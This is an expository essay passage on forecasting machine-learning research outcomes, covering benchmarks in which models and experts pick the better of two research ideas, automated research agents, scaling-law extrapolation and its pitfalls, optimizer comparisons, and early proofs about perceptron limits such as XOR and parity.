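Experts who average near 50% could still have good reason to be sure about a few pairs. *SciPredict* (2026) found this pattern in a test based on natural science experiments. Its experts predicted about 20% of outcomes correctly, but they were right on 80% of the questions they considered most predictable and 5% of those they considered least predictable. If AI researchers can also tell which outcomes they are able to predict, their confident forecasts deserve much more weight than their average score implies. Testing this would require asking them how sure they are about each pair and scoring their calibration.

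### A larger dataset from public leaderboards

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a larger set of 11,488 pairs of ideas from Papers with Code, a website that ranked published methods by their benchmark results. They kept 869 pairs for testing and fine-tuned small models with 8 billion parameters on the rest. The best of these scored 77.1%, while GPT-5, without this training, scored 61.1%. A model again had to answer correctly whichever idea came first, and Mule and colleagues put random guessing at 25%.

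Even that may be too high for a model that chooses mainly by the order in which the ideas appear. Before fine-tuning, one of the small models scored 3.6% on a separate set of pairs.

The 77.1% is weaker evidence of forecasting ability than it looks. No idea appeared in both the training and test sets, but the two sets covered the same years and many of the same leaderboards. A model could therefore judge earlier ideas by learning from later results which kinds of method had done well, and a real forecaster would not have those results.

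Mule and colleagues also tested the models on a harder set of 705 pairs, from papers that reported results in 2024 or later on subjects other than language, such as speech synthesis and the properties of molecules. The fine-tuned model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%, so fine-tuning no longer gave an advantage. The best of their other models reached 49.1%. Both the subject and the period had changed, so it is unclear which caused the drop. Either would be a problem for forecasting, because new learning methods tend to be more recent than the examples a forecaster has learned from and to come from unfamiliar areas.

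Without further training, the best small model scored 67.5% on the pairs that Wen and colleagues had collected, so some of what it had learned carried over to another team's questions. The model had also learned to give reasons for its choices, but these were often poor. For example, it would prefer an idea for being "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates.

### Ratings before and after the work

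Published results leave out most ideas that failed. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, avoided this problem by paying researchers to carry out ideas regardless of how promising they seemed. Each of 43 researchers received one randomly chosen idea from their preferred topics. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on experiments and a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know the source of each idea then scored the result from 1 to 10, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with those other reviewers had given the ideas alone.

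Before anyone carried out the ideas, reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 6.0 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.8. Afterwards, the AI ideas averaged 4.1 and the human ideas still averaged 4.8. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more, but the difference between the final scores could be due to chance. A later model might do better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the result is little evidence that AI ideas are worse in general. But the reviewers did favour a group of ideas that turned out to have no advantage.

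The scores of individual ideas are more informative about foresight. Si and colleagues calculated the correlation between ratings from before and after the ideas were carried out, where 1 would mean the early ratings predicted the later ones perfectly and 0 that they were no use. For overall quality, the correlation was 0.16 for the human ideas and −0.09 for the AI ideas. For effectiveness, it was 0.02 for the human ideas and 0.17 for the AI ideas. With only 19 human ideas, a correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6, so reviewers might have had moderate skill that the experiment was too small to detect. Disagreement among reviewers would also have lowered the correlation, even if the ideas were predictable.

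The reviewers' comments help explain why the early ratings predicted results so poorly. When reviewers saw only the idea, they often assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting that would be. One called the outcome "pretty hard to predict". When they saw the experiments, they noticed problems that had rarely come up in the early reviews, such as a method that barely improved on a simpler one, cost too much to run, or lacked a comparison with earlier work. Some proposals also relied on impractical resources. Six AI ideas called for human evaluation, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring, but leaving those six out didn't change the result.

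Wen and colleagues used some of these unpublished projects to test their system on ideas it could not have read about. The system correctly predicted whether the new idea would beat its baseline, the existing method used for comparison, in 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%, with an interval from 47% to 80%). The result is encouraging but weak. If most of the new ideas lost, a forecaster could have scored well by always choosing the baseline.

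### From small improvements to new methods

In the main test by Wen and colleagues, both ideas in each pair come from the same paper. Researchers usually favour their own method. They tune it more carefully than its rivals, choose benchmarks that suit it, and probably don't publish if it still loses. A forecaster who can tell which idea the paper proposes can therefore do well without knowing whether it is good.

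Wen and colleagues looked for shortcuts of this kind. Their system was about as accurate when the older idea won as when the newer one did, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't lead it to pick them. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of other features the system might rely on, such as complexity, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the winner had more of the feature and 68.5% when it didn't. So the system somewhat favored ideas with these features but did not depend completely on any one of them. This is good evidence that a single simple shortcut doesn't explain the 77% accuracy. However, these tests can't correct for the missing failures, which are absent from both the training and the test data.

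Using leaderboards partly solves the problem of favouritism, since the two methods in a pair can come from different teams. But then one team may have won because it had more computing power or a better base model. Wen and colleagues avoided this by comparing methods only within single papers, which leaves their dataset more exposed to favouritism.

A more serious limitation for forecasting is that these tests define the better idea as the one that scored higher at the scale and on the benchmarks of its day. Wen and colleagues discard ties, so a test like theirs would have excluded the 1995 tie between SVMs and neural networks on handwritten digits. A dataset built from the first two ImageNet contests would have recorded the SVM as the winner. Answering every question in that dataset correctly would not have helped a forecaster predict AlexNet, and might have made the forecaster more confident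 in the wrong answer.

Most of the ideas in these tests are also small. Si and colleagues commissioned only projects on new ways of prompting an existing language model, so that a researcher could finish each one in three months. Nobody has comparable data on new paradigms, because there have been only a handful in seventy years and each took a long time to succeed. Skill at judging prompting methods may carry over to judging architectures, but none of these experiments tested that.

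Picking the better of two ideas is much easier than finding the best of many. Suppose a laboratory runs a knockout tournament among 16 ideas, with a forecaster deciding each match. The best idea has to survive four rounds. If the forecaster is right 64.4% of the time in every round, the best idea wins with probability 0.644⁴, or about 17%. At 77% accuracy the chance is about 35%, and with random picks it is about 6%. Such a forecaster could save the laboratory a good deal of money but would still usually fail to identify the best idea.

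### Machines that test ideas instead of judging them

If predictions are this unreliable, a laboratory might do better to try as many ideas as it can. AI research agents now do this automatically. A language model proposes a change to some code, a computer runs and scores the new version, and the agent builds on whatever worked. Several teams have measured how much prediction still improves this process.

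In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose single changes to working programs for eight small tasks, such as detecting toxic comments or predicting taxi fares. Half the changes were meant to improve the score, and half were meant to seem plausible but worsen it. Five models then predicted the result of each change from the code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would improve or worsen for 82% of the 269 usable ideas. Its predictions explained about half the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49). Under a simple statistical model, its top-ranked idea would give √0.49, or about 70%, of the gain from the best idea available.

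Unlike Wen and colleagues' system, these models had no special training on past outcomes, so general-purpose models may have gained some of this skill since 2025. The comparison is loose, though, because the tasks were past Kaggle competitions, and the models may have read about other people's solutions. Each experiment also ran only once and for at most 15 minutes, so some of the measured changes were noise. The models were less impressive at coming up with good ideas themselves. Only 62% of GPT-6 Astra's attempts to improve a score succeeded.

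Short experiments can help a model judge which research idea is better. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, took 1,000 pairs of candidate programs from earlier runs of a research agent. They asked models which candidate would lead to the higher score, counting later improvements to it. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right between 64.7% and 67.4% of the time when they only read the plans, the code and the results of earlier attempts. With five minutes for pilot experiments, such as training on part of the data, GPT-5 reached 78.5%, which was most of the gain. Thirty minutes raised this to 82.8%, and four hours to 84.0%.

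Foster and colleagues then used a smaller model to guide a working agent, which had 24 hours on one GPU for each of 20 research tasks. At each step the agent wrote 15 candidates and had time to run only one in full. On a scale where 1 matches the best published result, it averaged 0.684 when it chose at random, 0.711 when the model judged candidates by reading them, and 0.729 when the model also ran five-minute pilots. With either kind of guidance, the agent reached the random agent's final score in about 15 hours. It would have averaged 0.748 if it had always chosen the candidate with the best validation score and the time spent running the others had not counted. Guidance with pilots therefore achieved about 70% of the possible gain over random choice. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, also found that modest accuracy can save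 a lot of time. Their models were right in 61.5% of comparisons when they had a report on the data, and an agent that predicted before it tested converged six times faster.

When tests take few resources, researchers can use prediction to decide what to test first. They can rely mostly on testing where a computer can score an answer quickly and reliably. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, repeatedly modifies programs and keeps those that score best. Si and colleagues cite its efficient new algorithms for matrix multiplication and its constructions for open mathematical problems. Because a computer can check such answers directly, the system can make an enormous number of bad guesses without anyone having to know in advance which guesses are good.

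Learning methods take more computing to check because testing one means training a model with it. Researchers have searched automatically for better reinforcement-learning rules, the formulas by which a system adjusts itself after a reward. Foster and colleagues note that one such project used a faster substitute because training a model with every proposed rule would have taken too long. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, a 2026 program, limits the computing needed by having agents experiment on a small language model that trains on one GPU. Stopping bad runs early would also save computing, but Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* that no forecaster could reliably identify failing runs from their first 20%.

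An agent also can't test an idea it never proposes. Both record results that Foster and colleagues report came from refining known techniques. In one, the agent adapted an existing language model and averaged its answers over different orders of the options. In the other, it wrote better prompts and took a majority vote over ten attempts. These improvements are useful, but they don't show that automated search will find a new method as important as the transformer.

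A laboratory can run very few full tests at the largest scale, so it has to rely on small ones, but the ranking of methods can change with scale. An automated researcher that tested ideas only on DeepSeek's small general-purpose models would have rejected the reinforcement learning that worked on DeepSeek's larger models.

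## What small training runs reveal about larger ones

Small runs are most informative when a laboratory wants to scale up a method it already uses. It can measure how the method improves across small runs of different sizes, fit a curve to the results and extend it. Such forecasts of loss have held over very large increases in compute. Forecasts of capabilities are less reliable, and comparing two methods is harder still because each has its own curve.

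### Extrapolating one method's loss

As training compute grows, a language model's loss tends to fall along a power law with a floor:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−b)

L(C) is the loss of the best model that can be trained with C floating-point operations. E is the irreducible loss, which remains at any amount of compute because text itself is unpredictable. The second term is the excess loss, which more training can reduce. A sets its size and b sets how quickly it shrinks, since ten times the compute multiplies the excess by 10^(−b).

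The formula follows from a more detailed one that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularised in 2022, in work known by the name of their model, Chinchilla. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, their fitted version was

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The second term is large if the model has too few parameters, and the third is large if it has too little data. Training takes about 6ND operations, so a compute budget fixes the product ND, and the laboratory has to choose the split that gives the lowest loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that, as compute grows, both terms shrink at the same rate under the best split. That rate is b = (0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15.

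Suppose a laboratory trains models with 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP, gets losses of 2.99 and 2.60, and takes E to be 1.69. The losses exceed E by 1.30 and 0.91, so ten times the compute multiplies the excess by 0.70. Reaching 10^24 FLOP takes four more tenfold increases, so the excess should fall to 0.91 × 0.70⁴, or about 0.22, giving a loss of about 1.91.

The forecast depends heavily on E, which is hard to estimate because the loss of every affordable run is still far above it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) notes that a later analysis of Hoffmann's own data put E at 1.8. With that value, the same two runs imply a loss of about 1.96 at 10^24 FLOP, which the first curve reaches with a quarter of the compute. Because b is small, minor errors in loss correspond to large errors in compute. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of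 Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calculates that with an exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss is equivalent to a 40% change in compute.

An early scaling law shows how a mistake in small runs can waste compute in large ones. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, concluded that a laboratory with more compute should use most of it to add parameters and relatively little to add data. Two years later Hoffmann's group found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. By then developers had trained large models on too little text. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices that matter most in small models, such as whether to count the parameters that turn tokens into numbers. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that by 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a laboratory following Kaplan's rule would need 3.7 times as much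 compute to match the performance of one following Hoffmann's. The two rules perform similarly at the scales Kaplan's group tested, so more runs of that size would probably not have exposed the problem.

Poor tuning of hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training, can hide a scaling law. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried four combinations of hyperparameters at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and it predicted the larger model's performance accurately only with 256.

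Small models can distort forecasts about larger ones because they are harder to tune. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of training settings came close to the best possible loss in a 4-million-parameter model, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four combinations at random therefore has a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. As a result, small models tend to look worse than they are, which distorts the slope of the curve used for forecasting. Researchers can tune the smallest models more thoroughly, since each trains in under an hour on one GPU. The team warns that even with good tuning, small errors compound when researchers extrapolate a long way.

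### The forecast for GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind was for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. According to the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a body of the company's own code that was not in the training data. It did this by fitting a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller runs, which used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the large run began, without using any of that run's partial results, and the finished model's loss was very close to the prediction.

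OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. This time it extrapolated from runs that used at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and extended the trend in the average logarithm of the success rate for each group. The forecasts were mostly accurate, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

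The GPT-4 Technical Report acknowledged that other abilities were still hard to predict. Its example was a task called hindsight neglect, in which a model has to judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, even if the bet lost. Earlier models had become worse at this as they grew, so anyone extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did very well. The report also gave no forecasts for the professional exams that attracted most of the publicity.

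This is strong evidence that loss can be predictable over a 10,000-fold range of compute. However, OpenAI chose which forecasts to publish, and it didn't disclose GPT-4's compute or architecture, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. The forecast also concerned a method that OpenAI had already settled on and could run at every size, so it provides no evidence about whether another method would have done better.

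### Why predictable loss does not give predictable capability

Jason Wei and colleagues had called such surprises emergent abilities in 2022, meaning abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. In one of their examples, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers, but scores rose sharply at that size.

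In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer gets credit, the expected score is q⁵. As q rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. The model has improved gradually, but on a chart the ability seems to appear suddenly. When Schaeffer's group gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the improvement in arithmetic looked much smoother.

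Under this explanation, forecasters can extrapolate q and then calculate the score that matters to users, but the calculation magnifies errors in q. If a forecaster expects q to be 0.90, give or take 0.03, the score could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The explanation also doesn't cover every case. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work in which some abilities still appeared suddenly after researchers changed the metric.

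Emergence is only one way for a forecast to fail. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study whose researchers had reported that performance scales reliably. They looked for tasks in which the score followed a simple transformation of the loss, such as

score = a·exp(c·x) + b

where x is the loss and a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly in this way. In the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend.

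The same task also behaved differently across experiments. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a clean curve in another. One known difference is that the first study offered fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study, probably because the models tested there covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the irregularity therefore comes from how the experiments were set up, so 39% is not a general estimate of the share of abilities that are predictable.

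Other work gives more reason for optimism. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that task accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute when researchers control the conditions closely. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the records of many publicly available models to predict how accuracy would change. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula. The team includes all three researchers who reported the 39% figure. The two results are compatible because a flexible model can predict an irregular curve if it was trained on similar ones, and even the simple formula was usually off by only a few points. But a low average error over 66 tasks can hide a large error on the task that matters for a decision.

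A laboratory comparing methods can sometimes avoid forecasting capability. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities when their loss is the same, even if their sizes and architectures differ. The laboratory can then choose the method with the lower predicted loss without knowing what the resulting model will be able to do. This doesn't work when the training data differ. In one comparison by Lourie, Hu and Cho, measuring loss on computer code instead of web text changed which of two training sets appeared better for a question-answering task. Models with similar pretraining can also end up with different abilities after later stages of training, and reinforcement learning is now one of the most important of those stages.

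### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, researchers usually track the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. It can't exceed 100%, so a curve for it must eventually flatten. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used a sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^k)

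R₀ is the pass rate at the start and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and k controls how steeply it improves. If k is 2, close to the value they found for their best recipe in one set of experiments, the model has made 80% of its gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the project. In the longest run, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured its pass rate on 1,000 others from the same collection. They fitted the sigmoid to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000, and the later results followed the curve closely. For a larger model, they extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. These fits predicted performance at two to three times the compute they were based on, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from runs that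 used at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. Doubling the compute also adds little once a curve has begun to flatten, so a forecaster could do fairly well by predicting a small gain.

The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the choice of formula. For the longest run, the sigmoid gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and the actual pass rate levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same 50,000 hours gave a ceiling of 100%. When Khatri and colleagues left out more of the early results, the power law's ceiling fell to 74%, while the sigmoid's stayed the same. This is a good reason to prefer the sigmoid here, but they used this run's outcome to justify choosing it, so the run isn't a fully independent test.

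Most reinforcement-learning runs end before the data can show whether performance will level off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the sigmoid, which has a ceiling, with a formula that has none, in which performance rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. Both fitted the observed results almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99, so a good fit to the early part of a run is very weak evidence about where performance will level off, or whether it will do so soon. The paper's forecasts for mathematics were very reliable up to twice the compute, but those for coding and planning varied more.

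Even a well-measured ceiling applies only to one model, one set of problems and one training recipe. Khatri and colleagues raised the estimated ceiling of one recipe from 52% to 61% by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. Rounding error had therefore caused part of the plateau at 52%, which someone watching only the first recipe could have mistaken for the limit of reinforcement learning. Letting the model write longer answers and training on more problems at each step also raised the ceiling. A larger model surpassed the smaller one's results with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

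Several of these improvements looked bad at first. Models that wrote longer answers learned more slowly, and runs with more problems per step were behind early on. A laboratory that compared the versions after a short run would have kept the worse one.

### When two curves cross

The same can happen in pretraining if two methods have different exponents. Suppose methods P and Q have the same irreducible loss. P starts with the smaller excess, but Q's excess shrinks faster:

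| Compute (FLOP) | Excess loss of P, 10·C^(−0.05) | Excess loss of Q, 100·C^(−0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.58 | 2.51 |
| 10^18 | 1.26 | 1.58 |
| 10^20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10^22 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 10^24 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

At 10^18 FLOP, P is clearly better, and Q needs ten times as much compute to match it. The curves cross at 10^20. By 10^22, P needs 100 times as much compute to match Q. In general, two curves with coefficients A₁ and A₂ and exponents b₁ and b₂ cross at

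C* = (A₂/A₁)^(1/(b₂ − b₁))

A laboratory limited to 10^18 FLOP per run could still predict that Q will overtake P if it compared the slopes of their curves as well as their latest scores, because P's lead shrinks from 0.93 to 0.32 between 10^16 and 10^18. Estimating when the curves will cross is much harder. If Q's true exponent were 0.07, with the same loss at 10^18, the crossing would move from 10^20 to 10^23 FLOP. A small error in the slope could therefore lead a laboratory to switch to Q at a thousandth of the compute at which Q actually overtakes P.

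Gundlach and colleagues looked for differences like this in the history of language models. They trained LSTMs and transformers with up to about 29 million parameters and fitted a power law to each. The exponent was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. In the current version of the paper, that advantage is 7.9 times at a higher loss and 29 times at a lower one. The figures of 6.3 and 26 times that Epoch AI described came from an earlier version.

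The fitted curves cross at about 9 × 10^12 FLOP, far below the 10^16 at which the fits begin, and the transformer was already ahead in the runs used for the fits. Someone who compared the two methods in those runs would have chosen correctly but badly underestimated how much the choice would matter at larger scales. The reinforcement learning that failed in DeepSeek's small models and worked in its large ones is a better example of a method that small tests would have rejected.

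Most other changes to language models had much smaller effects. When Gundlach and colleagues removed later improvements from the transformer, including newer ways of encoding word order and a newer activation function, the exponent hardly changed. Each improvement reduced the compute needed by less than half. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM, implied a 21.7-fold improvement in small models, but the combined changes produced only a 7.9-fold improvement. A laboratory that tests changes one at a time and multiplies the gains will overestimate their combined effect.

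Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about the scale of notable models in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. Switching to the transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and dividing the compute budget between model size and training data by Hoffmann's rule instead of Kaplan's accounts for another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total. If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady series of inventions came from running a few inventions at ever larger scale, which affects forecasters' estimates of yearly algorithmic progress.

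The extrapolation is very long. Epoch AI pointed out that the LSTM runs in the earlier version stopped below 10^17 FLOP, while that version's curves implied a gain of over 20,000 times at 10^23. Gundlach and colleagues have since found that their newer total would range from 485 to 35,860 if the gap between the LSTM's and transformer's exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the losses at 10^16 FLOP unchanged. The two changes still account for most of the total throughout that range. So the evidence that the transformer's advantage grew is much stronger than the evidence for any particular figure at modern scale.

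Gundlach and colleagues concede that better tuning might also narrow the gap or even change the LSTM's exponent. They found very little research on scaling LSTMs, whereas many people have spent years learning how to train transformers, and LSTMs have not had an equally thorough search. Other studies disagree on whether exponents vary between methods. Some earlier comparisons of architectures found little difference, but one on speech also found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs.

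### Re-tests of architectures and optimizers

Independent re-tests of new methods have often found smaller advantages than their inventors claimed. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues, mostly at Google, tried many published modifications of the transformer in a single codebase. Most made no meaningful difference, and many of those that helped were minor changes or had been developed in that same codebase. The following year Yi Tay and colleagues compared ten architectures at several sizes and found that the best one could change with scale.

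Optimizers, the rules that convert the error signal into changes to a model's parameters, have been tested more recently. For years the standard choice has been AdamW, which adjusts each parameter separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon and Soap treat the parameters as matrices, and developers of these and other alternatives have claimed that they train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that many of these comparisons had used a badly tuned AdamW. Several used settings copied from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, a speedup as large as most of the claimed improvements.

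One study compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with up to 520 million parameters. It tuned each optimizer by varying one hyperparameter at a time, keeping any value that clearly helped, and repeating until no change did. It defined speed-up as the amount of data AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer used. No optimizer had a speed-up above 1.4. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, and their models did no better than AdamW's on an average of ten benchmarks. A curve fitted to the results predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

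The ranking also depended on when researchers measured it. Muon was the best optimizer with moderate amounts of data, but Soap and another matrix method overtook it when the team used eight times the standard amount. Loss curves could also cross during training as the learning rate fell towards the end, so comparing two runs halfway through can give the wrong answer.

Qiu and colleagues dispute that matrix optimizers' advantage over AdamW has to shrink as models grow. They argue that large models are impractical to tune thoroughly, so researchers carry settings over from small ones, and the rules they use for AdamW may not suit matrix optimizers. They derived separate rules for how the settings should change with a model's width and depth. With these rules, Muon, Soap and the related optimizer Shampoo remained about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters.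 When the researchers did not adjust the settings for model size, the advantage quickly disappeared.

Wen, Hall and colleagues fitted formulas to the best hyperparameters for smaller models and used them to choose settings at 1.2 billion parameters. They checked AdamW's predicted settings with a full search at that size and found them nearly optimal, but they describe no such check for Muon. If Muon's predicted settings were worse, that would have shrunk its advantage. The two teams also used different amounts of data, which may be part of the explanation.

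Both teams agree that the claimed twofold speed-up was too high. They disagree about the trend as models grow, which matters more to a laboratory planning a large run. If one team's trend continues, Muon would not be worth using by 7 billion parameters, but if the other's does, it would still offer a worthwhile saving. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. This shows that the method can work at that scale, but not that AdamW would have done worse.

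Careful small experiments can sometimes settle a question about architecture. Lourie, Cho and colleagues re-examined where to place a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network at a manageable size. The original design put them after each main operation, and researchers took years to conclude that they worked better before it. By thoroughly tuning small models, the team found that the newer arrangement improves relative to the old one as models grow. They knew the accepted answer when they designed the test, so applying the same procedure to an open question would be a better trial.

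### What a laboratory can learn before the large run

Suppose a laboratory plans four test runs, using 1/10,000, 1/1,000, 1/100 and 1/10 of the final run's compute. Together they use about 11% as much compute as the final run. Trying 256 combinations of hyperparameters at the smallest size would add less than 3%, but doing the same at the next size would add more than 25%. The laboratory can therefore search thoroughly only at the smallest size and has to use rules to choose the settings for larger models. If it is comparing two methods, a rule that suits only one of them can make the worse method look better.

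Small training runs can give a laboratory a good estimate of the final loss a familiar method will reach in a large run. During the large run, a loss well above the predicted curve suggests a fault in the code, data or settings. The laboratory can then stop early and investigate, which could easily save more money than the small runs cost.

The tests can also eliminate many rival methods. If a new method is behind at every size after equal tuning and the gap is growing, there is little reason to try it at full scale. If it is behind but catching up, the run at one tenth of the final compute is especially useful because it requires the least extrapolation. A method that fails completely in small models is the hardest to judge because its scores show no trend to extrapolate. The laboratory then has to rely on theory or a hunch to decide whether to pay for a larger test.

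Gundlach and colleagues infer that a shortage of compute could prevent researchers from finding better methods as well as from making full use of the ones they have, because some improvements are small or even negative until a model is large. A field short of compute could then appear to have run out of ideas, since small experiments would give disappointing results whether the field lacked compute or good methods.

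A smooth loss curve does not show that progress will continue. Researchers who extend a power law assume that the exponent will stay the same and that they can keep supplying suitable data. Completed runs support those assumptions only within the range they cover. If the method stops improving beyond that range, the laboratory may not find out until a large model misses its forecast, after it has paid for most of the run.

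## Proofs that a method cannot do something

A mathematical proof could warn a laboratory of limits that small training runs can't reveal, because it applies at every scale, including those nobody has tried. Researchers have proved limits on the perceptron and on the transformer. Both sets of proofs are still valid, but researchers got past the limits by changing the method.

### Why one layer cannot compute XOR

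The simplest case has two inputs, each either 0 or 1. Exclusive-or, or XOR, is the rule that answers 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a single-layer perceptron gives the inputs weights w₁ and w₂ and answers 1 if their weighted sum exceeds a threshold θ. To compute XOR, it would have to meet four conditions:

| Inputs | Correct answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
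| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

The second and third conditions together give w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is at least zero, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. No suitable weights exist, so training cannot find them.

One extra unit fixes this. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes a network with a hidden unit, which sits between the inputs and the output and fires only when both inputs are 1. Each active input adds 1 to the output unit's total, the hidden unit subtracts 2 when it fires, and the output unit's threshold is 0.5. One active input gives a total of 1, so the output unit fires, but two give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it doesn't.

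XOR is one of many rules that a single-layer perceptron cannot compute. A single-layer perceptron can compute 14 of the 16 possible rules for two inputs, but only 104 of the 256 for three inputs and 1,882 of the 65,536 for four. J. K. Hawkins described this decline in a 1961 review, using XOR as his example, and added that networks with more layers could compute any such rule. Rosenblatt's training rule was certain to find the right weights for a single-layer perceptron if they existed, but nobody had an equivalent for the hidden units in the extra layers. Bernard Widrow, who ran another neural network project at Stanford, told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded".

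### What Minsky and Papert proved in 1969

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT made these limits famous in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They analysed a machine with a grid of input points, a layer of fixed units that each took input from some of the points, and an output unit that computed a weighted sum of the results. They limited each fixed unit to a small part of the grid because they thought such a machine was interesting only if it combined many simple, local observations.

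Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity, or whether the number of active points on a grid is odd, only if at least one of its fixed units is connected to every point on the grid. (With two points, parity is XOR.) Rosenblatt's Mark I perceptron had 400 input points, and each unit received at most 40 connections, so it could not compute parity.

Another result is that a perceptron cannot always tell whether the active points form a single connected figure if none of its units can see both ends of a long figure. Minsky and Papert considered four long figures that differ only at their ends. The first is in separate pieces. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both leaves the figure in pieces. To classify the figures correctly, each change alone has to raise the output unit's total above the threshold. Because no unit sees both ends, the two changes together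 raise the total further, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the last figure as connected. This is the XOR argument again, with the two ends as the inputs.

David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people can't see parity in a large set of dots either. He also objected that Rosenblatt's group had regarded the simple perceptron only as a first step towards machines with several layers and feedback.

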